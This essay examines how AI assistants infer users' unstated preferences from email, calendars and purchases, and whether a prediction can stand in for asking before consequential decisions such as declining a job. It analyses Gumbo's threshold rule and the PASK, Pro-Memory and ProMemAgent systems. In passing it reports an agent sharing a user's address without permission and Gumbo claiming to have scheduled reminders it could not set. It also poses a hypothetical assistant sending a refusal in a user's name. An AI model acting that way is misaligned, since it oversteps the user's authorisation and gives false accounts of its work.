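# Inferring a user's private preferences from past behaviour, and the limits of deciding major matters on that basis

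## What preference inference is, and which decisions count as consequential

Preference inference means using a record of a person's past behaviour to estimate what they want. Online shops and streaming services have done this for decades, mostly to choose which product or film to show next. AI assistants now do it with far more material, because their users let them read email, calendars and bank records. They can also do more with the result, such as make bookings, send messages and pay for things. An assistant with a few years of someone's records may be able to guess how that person would answer a question before anyone asks it. People disagree about what such a guess entitles the assistant to do, and the disagreement matters most for major decisions.

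### Private, stated and revealed preferences

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. Someone who would rather have tea than coffee prefers tea, even if they have never put it into words. A desire is for a single thing, and a person can have several that conflict. For example, a woman may want a better job and also want to live near her parents. If the better job is far away and her present job is close to them, she has a preference between the two only when she ranks one above the other.

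A private preference is one that the person has not told the assistant, and may not have told anyone, though it need not be a secret. For example, a traveller who has booked an aisle seat on every flight for three years has probably never thought the preference worth mentioning, and may not have noticed the habit.

When an assistant follows a written instruction, it works from a stated preference, which is what a person says they want. When preferences are private, the assistant has only behaviour to go on, and the usual tool is revealed preference, the ranking that an observer infers from a person's choices. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 to build a theory of consumer demand without measuring satisfaction directly. For example, a shopper who could have bought either pears or apples, and bought apples, has revealed a preference for apples.

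Stated preferences can conflict with preferences inferred from behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of Netflix, which once ran a public contest to improve its film recommendations using customers' DVD ratings, a form of stated preference. Netflix later found it more useful for its business to track what customers watched, and eventually whether they kept subscribing. This doesn't show which record came closer to what customers wanted. Gorman and Armstrong doubt that either kind of evidence is enough. People often fail to say what they really want, and inferring preferences from choices assumes that people choose rationally. Small changes in how options are presented can change what people pick.

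Gorman and Armstrong use a simulated video service to show that a system can predict behaviour very well and still serve the person badly. Each day the service picks one of 1,000 videos for a user, and it succeeds if the user watches to the end. Half of each video's features, such as genre and characters, relate to the user's tastes. The other half are tricks, such as cliff-hangers, that keep people watching without giving them anything they value. Across 150 simulated users, a service given both their tastes and their weaknesses for these tricks succeeded about 77% of the time, while one that chose the video each user would like best succeeded about 46% of the time. But the first service left users at about −2.4 and the second at about +3, on a scale where zero represents the user doing something else with the time. Gorman and Armstrong built the split between tastes and tricks into the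 model, so these figures don't measure how real viewers behave.

### What current assistants can read and do

In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that all the leading AI labs were working on systems with some understanding of a user's preferences that could handle tasks on their own. By December such systems were cheap or free. OpenAI sells agents called Dots, which keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch announcement, a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and learns the user's preferences and way of thinking while working with them. Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) reported that OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month plan worldwide on 2 December. A personal account had previously needed a plan starting at $100. According to Woodward's *Put Gemini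 to work for you* (2026), Google's equivalent, Tasks in Gemini, became free in six countries in November. Meta's agent, Muse, is also free, and Meta says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created one in its first month and a half.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) lists email inboxes, calendars, financial accounts and purchase histories among the things people now connect to their agents. An assistant uses these to build a user model, a stored set of inferences about the person. The assistant can then watch for apartment listings within a budget, phone a business, find a time for a meeting or fill in a saved login.

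NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes an ordinary case. Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, gave Muse access to his inbox and told it to clear out old emails. He had paid about $70 for a pair of dress shirts, and a later email from the same shop advertised them for less. Without being asked, Muse suggested that he request a price match. When the shop refused, Lindsey went back to Muse, which offered wording for a one-time courtesy exception. He sent that and got $54.11 back. He told NPR that he "never would have thought of it."

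### Predicting, proposing and deciding

It would be natural to say that Muse got Lindsey his refund, but that description runs together three separate acts.

Predicting a choice means estimating what a person would pick. The estimate can be wrong, but by itself it changes nothing outside the assistant. The suggestion about the shirts was based on the assumption, safe enough in this case, that Lindsey would like his money back.

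When the assistant proposes a plan, the person can accept, change or reject it. A poor prediction may do little harm, since a person who does not care about the $54 can ignore the message and lose only a few seconds. Proposing is still not neutral, because the assistant chooses which options the person sees, and the person may never think of the others.

A decision settles which option happens. It was Lindsey who wrote to the shop, twice. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a similar division of labour, in which a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Shoppers seem to care about having that final say. NPR cites surveys in which people were growing more comfortable with AI agents but still wanted to handle the final purchase themselves.

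A person can leave some decisions to an assistant through authorisation, which is the person's own act of permitting something to be done in their name. They can give it in advance and in general terms. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who announced the November changes to Tasks, told Gemini to arrange a service appointment when a warning light came on in his minivan. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, recounts that Gemini called two dealerships and found a time that fitted Woodward's calendar. Woodward did not have to pick the time himself, but he had authorised the appointment by asking for it.

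One user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. Sellers often give buyers an address, so a prediction that he would agree might well have been reasonable, but it would not have amounted to permission.

The companies require approval at some of these points. Keverenge reports that users of Dots approve every purchase. Gemini users can set a budget, and according to Steele the system needs a person's approval before it shares payment or private account details. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as buying something. These safeguards focus on money and account data, which are easy to recognise. An email that turns down an opportunity spends no money and need not contain account data, so these safeguards might not catch it.

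### Which decisions are consequential

A consequential decision is one that is hard or impossible to reverse, or that changes the course of a person's life, health, money, legal position or close relationships. Irreversibility matters here only when undoing the decision, or failing to undo it, would seriously harm the person, since even eating lunch can't be undone. How serious the harm is depends on the person. A $900 mistake that only annoys one household could make another miss a rent payment. A decision that costs nothing at the time can also determine where someone lives, whom they meet and what work is open to them ten years later. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "big decisions" for a narrower class, those that change the person who makes them.

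Priyanshu and colleagues tested agents on three kinds of purchase, including flights between Denver and Chicago that cost from $91 to $883. Most travellers who take the wrong flight lose some money and perhaps an afternoon, so choosing a flight is not usually consequential by this definition.

Choosing among their doctoral programmes in computer science, by contrast, is clearly a consequential decision. The net cost ranged from $61,000 a year to minus $20,000, where a negative cost means the student comes out ahead. The money matters less than the commitment, which lasts several years, usually ties the student to a particular city, and steers the career that follows. A student can leave after a year, but cannot get the year back, and the places they turned down will have gone to other people.

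Health insurance is the borderline case. The plans in the study, all for a single person in one Colorado postal district, cost between $85 and $1,350 a month. An American who picks badly can usually change plans at the next annual enrolment, so someone who stays healthy loses only a year of excess premiums. But if they fall seriously ill mid-year and find that the plan excludes the specialist they need, the same choice may affect both their health and their savings. People can't know in advance which will happen to them. An assistant will treat the choice as routine if it classifies decisions by their usual outcome, but not if it classifies them by their worst possible outcome.

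### Lena's job offer

An invented case helps compare what different views would permit. Lena has a job offer in another city. Her assistant has three years of her email, calendar and spending records. In that time she declined two similar offers, both while her father was ill. He has since recovered. Nothing in the records explains why she declined.

The assistant estimates a 0.8 probability that Lena would refuse the new offer. If it is well calibrated, then over many cases where it gives that estimate, the person refuses about four times out of five. The figure is only an estimate of what Lena would do. It doesn't measure how strongly she feels, since someone who is 80% likely to refuse may be close to torn, and it doesn't show that refusing would be good for her.

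The gap in the record matters because the two refusals have more than one possible explanation. Lena may have stayed to look after her father, in which case his recovery has removed the reason. She may not want to leave her city, in which case the refusals are a good guide to what she would decide now. Or she may have disliked something about those two jobs that the assistant cannot see. Her reasons are private in the sense defined above, and she could explain them in a sentence if asked.

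The assistant could next search for flats in the new city, which would commit Lena to nothing and help her picture the move. It could draft a refusal for her to read, which she could delete or change to an acceptance. Or it could send a refusal in her name. Google already lists both drafting replies and sending emails among the things a user can instruct Gemini to do, so going from drafting the refusal to sending it needs no new technology.

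All three concern the same job and rely on the same prediction, but only the last is consequential. Once the employer has read a refusal, it may offer the post to someone else before a second email can correct the mistake. Waiting will also lose Lena the job if the offer has a deadline and she does not see it in time.

There are four views on what the assistant may do with its 0.8 estimate. The first is that an accurate enough prediction can replace asking, so an assistant that knows what Lena would choose may act as if she had chosen it. The second is that the assistant should remain uncertain about what she wants and ask her. The third is that major decisions form preferences, so what Lena wants from life in the new city may depend on whether she goes, and no record of her past could contain it. The fourth is that the decision belongs to Lena even if the prediction is right, so the assistant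 may send the refusal only if she authorises it.

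## How an assistant turns recorded behaviour into candidate plans

An estimate like Lena's 0.8 depends on a series of smaller guesses. The assistant has to infer what it can about her from each email or calendar entry, and judge which of those conclusions still hold and which bear on a job offer. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system in which each of these steps can be inspected. The system infers plain English statements about a person from whatever they do on a computer, and these statements make up its General User Model, or GUM. An assistant named Gumbo uses the statements to make suggestions, some of which it carries out.

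### From screenshots to statements about a person

The assistant starts with a stream of observations. In the Mac version, a program takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a model that can read images uses the screenshots to describe in writing what was on the screen and what the user did. Another program copies the text of notifications. A privacy filter is then meant to remove anything the user would not expect the system to keep, such as a banking password.

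A language model reads each new observation and writes propositions, which are short statements about the user. It attaches its reasoning and a confidence between 0 and 1 to each one. The paper's main example starts with a friend's wedding invitation. The model gives "User is invited to friend's wedding" a confidence of 1.0 because the invitation is on the screen. It gives only 0.4 to the statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, because nothing on the screen mentions clothes and the user might already own a suit.

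To produce these confidences, the system asks the language model for a score from 1 to 10 and rescales it. Language models also assign internal probabilities to the words they generate, but Shaikh and colleagues found that those tend to be overconfident. The researchers instruct the model to score conservatively and warn it that a person may only have glanced at an application that appears on the screen. The score is still generated text, and is trustworthy only if such scores prove well calibrated.

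### Revising old statements and letting them fade

New propositions often repeat or contradict old ones, so the system searches its store for similar statements, and a language model sorts the results into near-copies, related statements and unrelated ones. It then rewrites the related ones together. For example, the GUM had stored a statement about the paper's first author, who likes ice cream: "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a score of 6 out of 10. It then inferred, also with a score of 6, that the user had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised statement was "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a score of 10.

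Two observations can support each other, so some rise in confidence makes sense. But the revised statement adds that the user was distracted, which was in neither of the old ones, and a person can read a recipe during a break without losing track of what they were doing. The same step could turn Lena's two refusals into "Lena does not want to leave her city".

Revision can also lower a proposition's score. If the score falls to zero, the proposition stays in the store, where the user can see it, but searches no longer return it by default.

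Some propositions go out of date faster than others, so the language model also gives each one a decay score. When the system searches its store, it multiplies a proposition's relevance by exp(−2 × decay × age in days). A proposition with a decay of 0.6 keeps about 30% of its relevance after one day, while one with a decay of 0.1 keeps about 82% after a day and 25% after a week. The paper is inconsistent about whether a higher score means faster or slower decay. An earlier passage gives the lasting fact that the author is a PhD student a decay of 1.0 and a passing bug hunt 0.6, but under the formula the student fact would fade faster.

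These settings suit a system that ran for a few days. Even at 0.1, a proposition would keep only a four-hundredth of its relevance after a month, unless new observations refreshed it. Lena's refusals might be two years old, so a search would be unlikely to find them. An application can switch the decay off, but a GUM that gave old and new propositions equal weight would treat her father's illness as current. Uneven decay could be worse. If "Lena's father is ill" fades because it looks temporary, while "Lena turns down jobs in other cities" stays because it looks like a lasting trait, the user model will record her refusals without the reason for them.

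### From statements to suggestions

Each new proposition prompts Gumbo to generate suggestions for helping the user. In the wedding example, it retrieves three related statements: the user is probably going to a friend's wedding in Chicago (0.8), owns no suitable formal wear (0.6) and needs to budget (0.5). The statement about formal wear is based on recent visits to clothing sites, and the one about budgeting on checks of a bank account. Gumbo passes all this to the language model, which generates five concrete suggestions at a time. One of them is to search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago.

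If the three statements were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24. Gumbo instead has the model separately estimate the probability that the user would find any value in the suggestion. That is reasonable for suits, since a list of cheap rental shops can help even a guest who has plenty of money. But some plans work only if every premise holds, and for those a separate estimate can hide how unlikely it is that they all do.

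The five suggestions are plausible options sampled from a language model, so they may not include the best one. For Lena, they might include a draft refusal and a list of flats but not a request to start the job six months later. She would then see only a choice between going and staying, even though she could also ask to delay.

Gumbo next removes suggestions that repeat earlier ones and filters the rest by expected usefulness. It also tries to carry out a suggestion before showing it to the user. For the wedding, it searches for rental shops and presents what it found, but it does not order a suit. Shaikh and colleagues allow execution only where it has no irreversible side effects. The version they tested could search the web, read files, run code and generate text or images, but they had switched off its ability to operate the computer, which made this limit easy to keep.

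If the user gives a suggestion a thumbs down, Gumbo writes that the user disliked it and passes that sentence to the GUM as another observation. The GUM then uses it to draw and revise inferences, as it does with any other observation.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Gumbo's filter compares the expected utility of showing a suggestion with that of showing nothing. Expected utility is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The filter is based on 1999 work by Eric Horvitz, one of the paper's authors, on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step.

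Let P be the probability that the suggestion is useful. If it is useful and Gumbo shows it, the user gains a benefit B. If it is useless and Gumbo shows it, the user pays C_FP, the cost of a false positive, for instance a broken train of thought. If it would have been useful and Gumbo shows nothing, the user pays C_FN, the cost of a false negative. Holding back a useless suggestion costs nothing. This gives two sums:

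Showing: P × B − (1 − P) × C_FP

Not showing: −P × C_FN

Showing is better when P × B − (1 − P) × C_FP is greater than −P × C_FN. Collecting the terms that contain P gives P × (B + C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP. Gumbo should therefore show the suggestion when

P > C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN)

This threshold is higher when an interruption would do more harm, and lower when the benefit would be larger or an omission would do more harm. Doubling all three quantities leaves the threshold unchanged because only their ratios matter.

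The same formula can cover an action as well as a suggestion if "doing" replaces "showing". The table applies it to two things Lena's assistant might do, using values invented for illustration.

| | Show Lena a flat search | Send Lena's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if right (B) | 10 | 100 |
| Cost if wrong (C_FP) | 2 | 300 |
| Cost of a missed chance (C_FN) | 3 | 0 |
| Threshold | 2 / 15, about 0.13 | 300 / 400 = 0.75 |

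An unwanted list of flats wastes only a few seconds of Lena's time, so the threshold for showing it is low, at 0.13. Suppose the list is useful only if she would take the job. The assistant estimates a 0.2 probability that she would, which is above the threshold, so it should show her the flats.

A wrong refusal could lose her a job she wanted, so the table scores it at −300, compared with 100 for a correct refusal. A missed chance to refuse scores zero because she can still refuse the job herself. At P = 0.8, the expected utility of sending the refusal is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, and the expected utility of doing nothing is zero. Under the expected-utility rule alone, the assistant should send the refusal.

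The assistant would therefore use the same estimate to show Lena flats in the new city and to turn down the job there. Both calculations are correct, but the actions conflict because the rule assesses each one separately. Shaikh and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem when too many individually worthwhile suggestions passed the threshold at once, so they limited suggestions to one a minute.

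Only the separate ban on irreversible actions would stop Gumbo from sending Lena's refusal, because nothing in the formula rules it out.

### What the rule leaves out

Under the rule, the assistant compares acting only with doing nothing, not with asking. A short question would take Lena a few seconds and remove most of the risk of losing a job she wanted.

In Gumbo, the same language model estimates P, the benefit and both costs, so one misreading can distort all of them. Suppose the model takes Lena's refusals as a sign that she loves her city. It will then overestimate the probability that she refuses, and it will probably also underestimate how bad a mistaken refusal would be, since a job elsewhere seems worth little to her. Both errors make the assistant more likely to send the refusal, and they can change the decision. If losing the job is five times as bad as a correct refusal is good,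 the threshold rises to 0.83 and the assistant should not send it. Checking whether the model's probabilities are calibrated would not reveal an error in the costs.

Gumbo scores the benefit and each cost from 1 to 10. The highest threshold this scale allows is 10 / 12, or about 0.83, when the cost of a false positive is 10 and the other two scores are 1. That is high enough for deciding whether to interrupt someone's work, but far too low for an action that could do a hundred times more harm than good, which should have a threshold of about 0.99.

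Urgency can also count twice. The model is instructed to consider urgency when scoring the benefit, and to consider the setbacks a person would face without help when scoring a false negative. A deadline can raise both scores, and because the formula adds them, the threshold then falls further than it should. A person facing a deadline also has less time to correct a mistake.

### How well the inferences held up

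Shaikh and colleagues first tested the statements on 18 people, mostly recruited at an academic institution. Each participant exported 200 recent emails, which the system read in order. The participants then marked statements about themselves as true or false, ten from the full system and ten from each of two cut-down versions. They accepted 76% of the full system's statements, including all of those at top confidence.

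Retrieval and revision barely affected accuracy, since the cut-down versions reached 73% and 74%, but they did improve the confidence scores. Confidence is usually assessed with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and the version without retrieval scored 0.36. But giving every statement the same 76% confidence would have scored about 0.18, so the system's confidences, taken at face value, were hardly more informative than the overall average. The main fault was underconfidence, as statements proved true more often than their scores suggested.

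The perfect record at top confidence may rest on a small sample. The full system's sample had 180 propositions, and only some of them had the top score. If 30 did, for example, a perfect record would still be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%. The system also made mistakes at fairly high scores below the maximum. Much of an inbox reflects what other people want from its owner, and one participant found that the GUM had given such a score to a proposition that treated a phishing email as evidence of their own interests.

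Describing someone in terms they accept is also much easier than predicting their choices. For example, participants accepted the statement that they were aware of the risks of investing, which is true of most adults. None of this tested whether the system could predict which of two jobs someone would take.

In the second test, Gumbo ran on five people's computers for five days, observing on the first day and making suggestions on the next four. The participants accepted 79% of the statements they checked, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that predicting 50% every time would have scored. Shaikh and colleagues call these results calibrated and attribute the error to underconfidence. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence for deciding whether to interrupt somebody, but it still means that the system's confidence scores should not be used directly as probabilities in the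 threshold rule.

Some of Gumbo's suggestions were very good. One participant, about to move across the country, got a plan that accounted for a roommate, a budget and the move-in date, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English. Another enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo offered ideas for the honeymoon instead of a full itinerary. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. About a fifth had the right idea but were carried out badly. In one case, Gumbo reported that it had scheduled reminders when it had no access to the notification system.

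A study of five people can show that such a system sometimes produces help its users value, but not how often it would do so for the public, especially as all five were acquaintances of the researchers or acquaintances of those acquaintances. Small samples are even worse at revealing rare harms. Even a fault that affected 45% of users would affect nobody in about one in twenty random samples of five people.

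The study also provides little evidence about consequential decisions. The moving plan helped with a move that the participant had already decided on. In the case closest to Lena's, a participant confirmed a statement that they were unhappy with their job. An assistant could reasonably start looking for vacancies on that basis, but being unhappy with a job doesn't necessarily mean wanting to leave it.

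All these figures come from Llama 3.3, an open model far weaker than those behind the assistants of late 2026. Current systems may well infer more accurately, but that alone would not fix the threshold rule.

### From Lumière to agents with long memories

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Microsoft Research began in 1993 to infer what users of programs such as Excel were trying to do and offer them unrequested help. It used a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a probability for each link. Signs such as a pause after a burst of activity or a search through several menus raised the probability that the user would welcome help. Experts set many of the probabilities by hand. The system gave evidence less weight as it aged, sometimes with a half-life counted in the user's actions.

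Before building the models, the team had human experts play the part of the software. People worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The experts could often work out what someone was doing, though with difficulty, and bad advice caused problems. Users took it seriously even though they knew the help system was experimental. When users tried the features it mentioned, the experts assumed they had guessed right and gave more bad advice.

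A modern assistant can fall into the same loop. If Lena browses flats because her assistant showed them to her, the record of her browsing looks like evidence that she wants to move. To avoid this, the user model would have to track which actions the assistant prompted.

Microsoft shipped a descendant of Lumière in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, best known for its animated paperclip, which dealt with tasks inside office software. A GUM can take in anything on a screen, and its language model estimates the benefits and drawbacks that designers of earlier systems had to estimate some other way.

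Commercial products have since adopted the idea. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo presents Pulse, an OpenAI feature that connects to email and calendar and adjusts to the user's feedback. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel arrangements and debugging among the jobs Pulse's successor can do, and OpenAI advertises work that arrives before the user thinks to ask for it. According to Meta (2026), Muse can act on a detail mentioned only once. For example, it can suggest a menu for a dinner party and recall the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations.

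TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that users can also adjust how proactive Muse is. In terms of the threshold rule, a setting like this could let people state how much they mind a needless interruption, whereas Gumbo relies on a language model to estimate this.

*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that follows a conversation and chooses at each step between silence, quick help and full assistance. Quick help, such as explaining a term, uses only the current conversation and usually takes less than a second. For full assistance, the agent first consults its long-term memory, and can still stay silent if it finds no good reason there to speak. *PASK* defines the agent's aim as the value of help minus a weighted penalty for intrusion, added up over time, whereas Gumbo's rule scores one suggestion at one moment.

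PASK keeps a short profile of stable traits that is always available to the model, a working memory for the current session, and a searchable archive of the full history. After each session it updates the profile. It lowers the weight of old preferences, strengthens those that new evidence supports, and overwrites faded ones that the evidence contradicts. It also discards weakly supported anomalies, which protects the profile from stray remarks, but a change of mind can look like an anomaly at first. If Lena had told one friend last week that she might go this time, the update could discard the most useful message in three years of records.

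The benchmark for PASK has 100 sessions of transcribed speech, with 3,936 turns in total. Help was needed in about 42% of the turns. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to helping when needed and keeping quiet when not. On this measure, PASK's model stayed above 80% however long the conversation ran, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 85.6% to 70.8% as conversations got longer. PASK's model had an advantage over the general-purpose models because Xie and colleagues had trained it on 2,000 sessions from the same collection effort.

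Adding memory can improve or worsen an assistant's offers of help, depending on the model. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a benchmark of coding and writing sessions in which the agent had to offer help unasked. The score, F1, is high only when an agent makes few unwanted offers and misses few good opportunities. Without any memory, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.51 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.17. Adding an ordinary search over past events lowered Haiku's score to 0.36 and raised Sonnet's to 0.61.

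Bei and colleagues argue that an agent can easily mistake a relevant memory for a reason to act. In their example, a user asks an agent to share some slides after approval. A later discussion of revisions leads the agent to recall the request, but sharing the slides then would be premature. Their system, Pro-Memory, stores each pending intention with its goal, any conditions, and the evidence behind it. When something new happens, the system can act, look up a missing fact, or wait. It drops an intention once the agent has acted on it or the user has withdrawn it. With Haiku, Pro-Memory raised the score to 0.66. With Sonnet, the score reached 0.74, but a judging model still rejected 39% of the agent's offers.

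Pro-Memory also separates the agent's abilities from the user's goals. An agent's ability to send an email is not evidence that the user wants one sent. Gumbo does not make this separation when it prompts a language model to suggest useful things Gumbo could do.

*ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer unstated intentions from descriptions of what a person's smart glasses and phone would pick up. When the system stores an event, it also records future situations in which the event might matter. If someone runs out of oat milk, for example, passing a grocery shop the next day can lead the system to retrieve that event. According to Xu and colleagues, Muse and dots still rely largely on goals that their users state.

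The test of ProMemAgent used timelines of 200 events each. Every scenario came in four versions. In one, the person had an unmet need and a chance to act on it. In the second there was no such chance, in the third the person had already dealt with the need, and in the fourth the need had never arisen. ProMemAgent wrongly offered help in 4.3% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. GPT-5.4, reading the whole timeline, did so in 24%, though it also found more of the real needs (77% against 67%). People and language models wrote the scenarios, so the correct answer for each unstated intention was known, as it would not be for a real person.

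ProMemAgent links events to later developments. Without these links, its rate of unwanted offers rose from 4.3% to 14.7%. Lena's assistant would need such links to connect her father's illness with his recovery. But ProMemAgent creates a link only when the later event contains explicit evidence for it, and Lena's records contain no explicit evidence that she turned down those two jobs because of her father.

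## The view that an accurate prediction can stand in for asking

On the first of the four views, the only reason to ask people what they want is to find out, so an assistant that already knows has no reason to ask. Families often work like this. A man who has made his wife's coffee for ten years does not ask every morning whether she takes milk. Lena's assistant knows her less well, but on this view the difference is only one of degree, so whether it should consult her depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

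### What economists infer from choices

People who hold this view draw much of their confidence in behaviour from economics. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson recalled that economists before the mid-1930s insisted that people maximised their satisfaction, but when pressed could say only that people would not have acted as they did unless it satisfied them most. No behaviour could have proved such a theory wrong. In his 1938 article, Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed a condition that an observer could check against a list of purchases.

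Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a café charges £2 for a coffee and £1 for a tea, and in one week a customer buys four coffees and one tea for £9. One coffee and four teas would have cost her only £6, so her choice reveals that she prefers the first combination. The next week the prices swap, and she buys one coffee and four teas, again for £9, although four coffees and one tea would have cost £6. The two purchases reveal opposite preferences, so no single ranking can explain both. If she buys combination q₁ at prices p₁ and combination q₂ at prices p₂, the axiom rules out having both p₁q₂ < p₁q₁ and p₂q₁ < p₂q₂.

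The weak axiom compares only two purchases at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle in which someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Hendrik Houthakker extended it to such chains in 1950. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that a theorem Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 gives the conditions under which a set of data is consistent with someone maximising utility. Hal Varian later named Afriat's condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If a person's purchases satisfy it, an economist can construct a utility function, a numerical scoring of the options, that reproduces them all. Usually many different functions would do so.

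*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how economists now estimate a utility function from a person's observed choices, then use it to predict choices the person has not yet faced. An assistant does much the same when it uses a user's two past refusals to predict a third.

None of this requires the café customer to have a ranking in her head. Samuelson compared the theory to the physics of a ball, which rolls down a slope as if to minimise a certain quantity but doesn't decide anything. Some economists go further and hold that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. Beck rejects this, partly because choices also depend on beliefs. In an example he discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Inferring from this that Sam likes wasabi would lead to bad predictions about what Sam will eat next.

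Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the theory can survive such cases if descriptions of the options take some account of the person's mind. On this account, Sam chose what looked like avocado. Beck also discusses Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee one day and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices look inconsistent until the description of her options includes the meeting. In the same way, Lena could accept the new job without contradicting either refusal, because leaving a father who is ill and leaving one who is well are different options. Revealed preference theory therefore does not support an assistant that treats all three offers as the same option, "job in another city".

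A few economists have also tied choice to what is good for people. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer as writing that in standard economics "welfare is defined to be synonymous with choice behavior". If so, a correct prediction of Lena's choice would also be a correct prediction of what is best for her. Schipper objects that a machine in a closed box could select one option over another, and by this definition the machine would have welfare. Even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right, their definition concerns what is good for Lena and leaves open who may make the choice.

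### The case for not asking

One practical argument for prediction is that asking takes time. An assistant that handled 40 small matters a day and asked a 20-second question about each would take more than 13 minutes of its user's day, or about 80 hours a year. Many people would soon stop reading the questions and approve everything, so they would still be interrupted but would have little control.

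In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect people to delegate to AI agents for two reasons. An agent may make better decisions than they would, or it may save them a lot of effort while deciding about as well or somewhat worse. Someone who delegates for the second reason has accepted some mistakes in exchange for not having to think about the matter.

On the earlier figures (100 for a correct refusal, −300 for a mistaken one and zero for doing nothing), sending Lena's refusal unasked is worth 20 on average. If the assistant asks first, it sends the refusal in the 80% of cases where Lena wants it and does nothing in the others, which is worth 80. The question therefore gains 60, which is the chance of a mistake (0.2) multiplied by its cost (300). An assistant that would otherwise act should ask whenever

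(1 − P) × C_FP > the cost of the question

Suppose a question does Lena a harm of 2, the same as an unwanted list of flats. The assistant would then have to be more than 99.3% sure before sending the refusal without asking. To book her an aisle seat without asking, it would only have to be more than 60% sure, if the wrong seat did her a harm of 5. An assistant that followed this view would therefore still need to ask sometimes, depending on the stakes.

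The calculation assumes that Lena's answer would be right, but supporters of the view doubt that people are good at saying what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent finds one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would never have accepted but did not think to rule out. The ticket may be non-refundable. Past bookings might have shown how long a layover the traveller would accept.

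People also rely on others who know them to judge what they would want. An executive's secretary turns down invitations without mentioning them, and doctors ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted. The secretary's example is weaker support than it seems for letting an AI system do the same, even if the system has read every email the executive ever sent and the secretary has been in the job only a year. The executive hired the secretary to do this, usually hears about the invitations that matter, and can complain about the ones that should have been accepted. A user who never learns of an invitation can't correct the assistant that declined it.

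### Acting on predicted approval

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a design in which an agent bases every decision on a prediction. *Approval directed agents* describes a person, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano offered this as an alternative to giving a machine a goal, since a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal might work against its owner and hide the fact. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would merely do mediocre work, and Hugh would notice.

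Arthur tries to predict Hugh's considered judgement, not what Hugh would say if interrupted. A later post, *Abstract approval-direction*, defines the target as how good the operator would consider an action "upon reflection". In one version, Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would settle on after a few hours. This gives the view an argument beyond saving time. Lena may have ten seconds to answer her assistant's question. If the assistant could predict what she would conclude after an afternoon's thought, its prediction might be a better guide to her wishes than her reply. But the prediction would be hard to check, because she usually won't spend an afternoon thinking about the question.

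Christiano pointed out that long reflection can change what a person cares about, so a prediction of where it would lead may not reflect the values of the person who has to live with the result. He thought a few hours of reflection would be close enough to ordinary life to keep this problem small.

Christiano imagines that Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh's ratings therefore need to reflect how bad a collapse would be.

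The same fault would affect Lena. If she gave 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, refusing without asking would have an expected rating of 0.8, because it would be the best action whenever she wanted to refuse. Asking would score at most 0.2. If she instead gave 0.9 to a correct refusal, 0 to a mistaken one, and 0.85 to a question whatever her answer, refusing without asking would have an expected rating of 0.72, so the agent would ask.

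Approval-direction is therefore less opposed to asking than it first appears. Arthur acts on predictions, but it can predict that Hugh would want to be consulted. Christiano relied on this when he argued that Hugh could prevent deep misunderstandings by approving of the decision to consult him. He thought a version that learned Hugh's approval from examples, as an assistant with three years of records might, was promising, but he would not have wanted to use it when the stakes were high.

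### Agents that negotiate for their users

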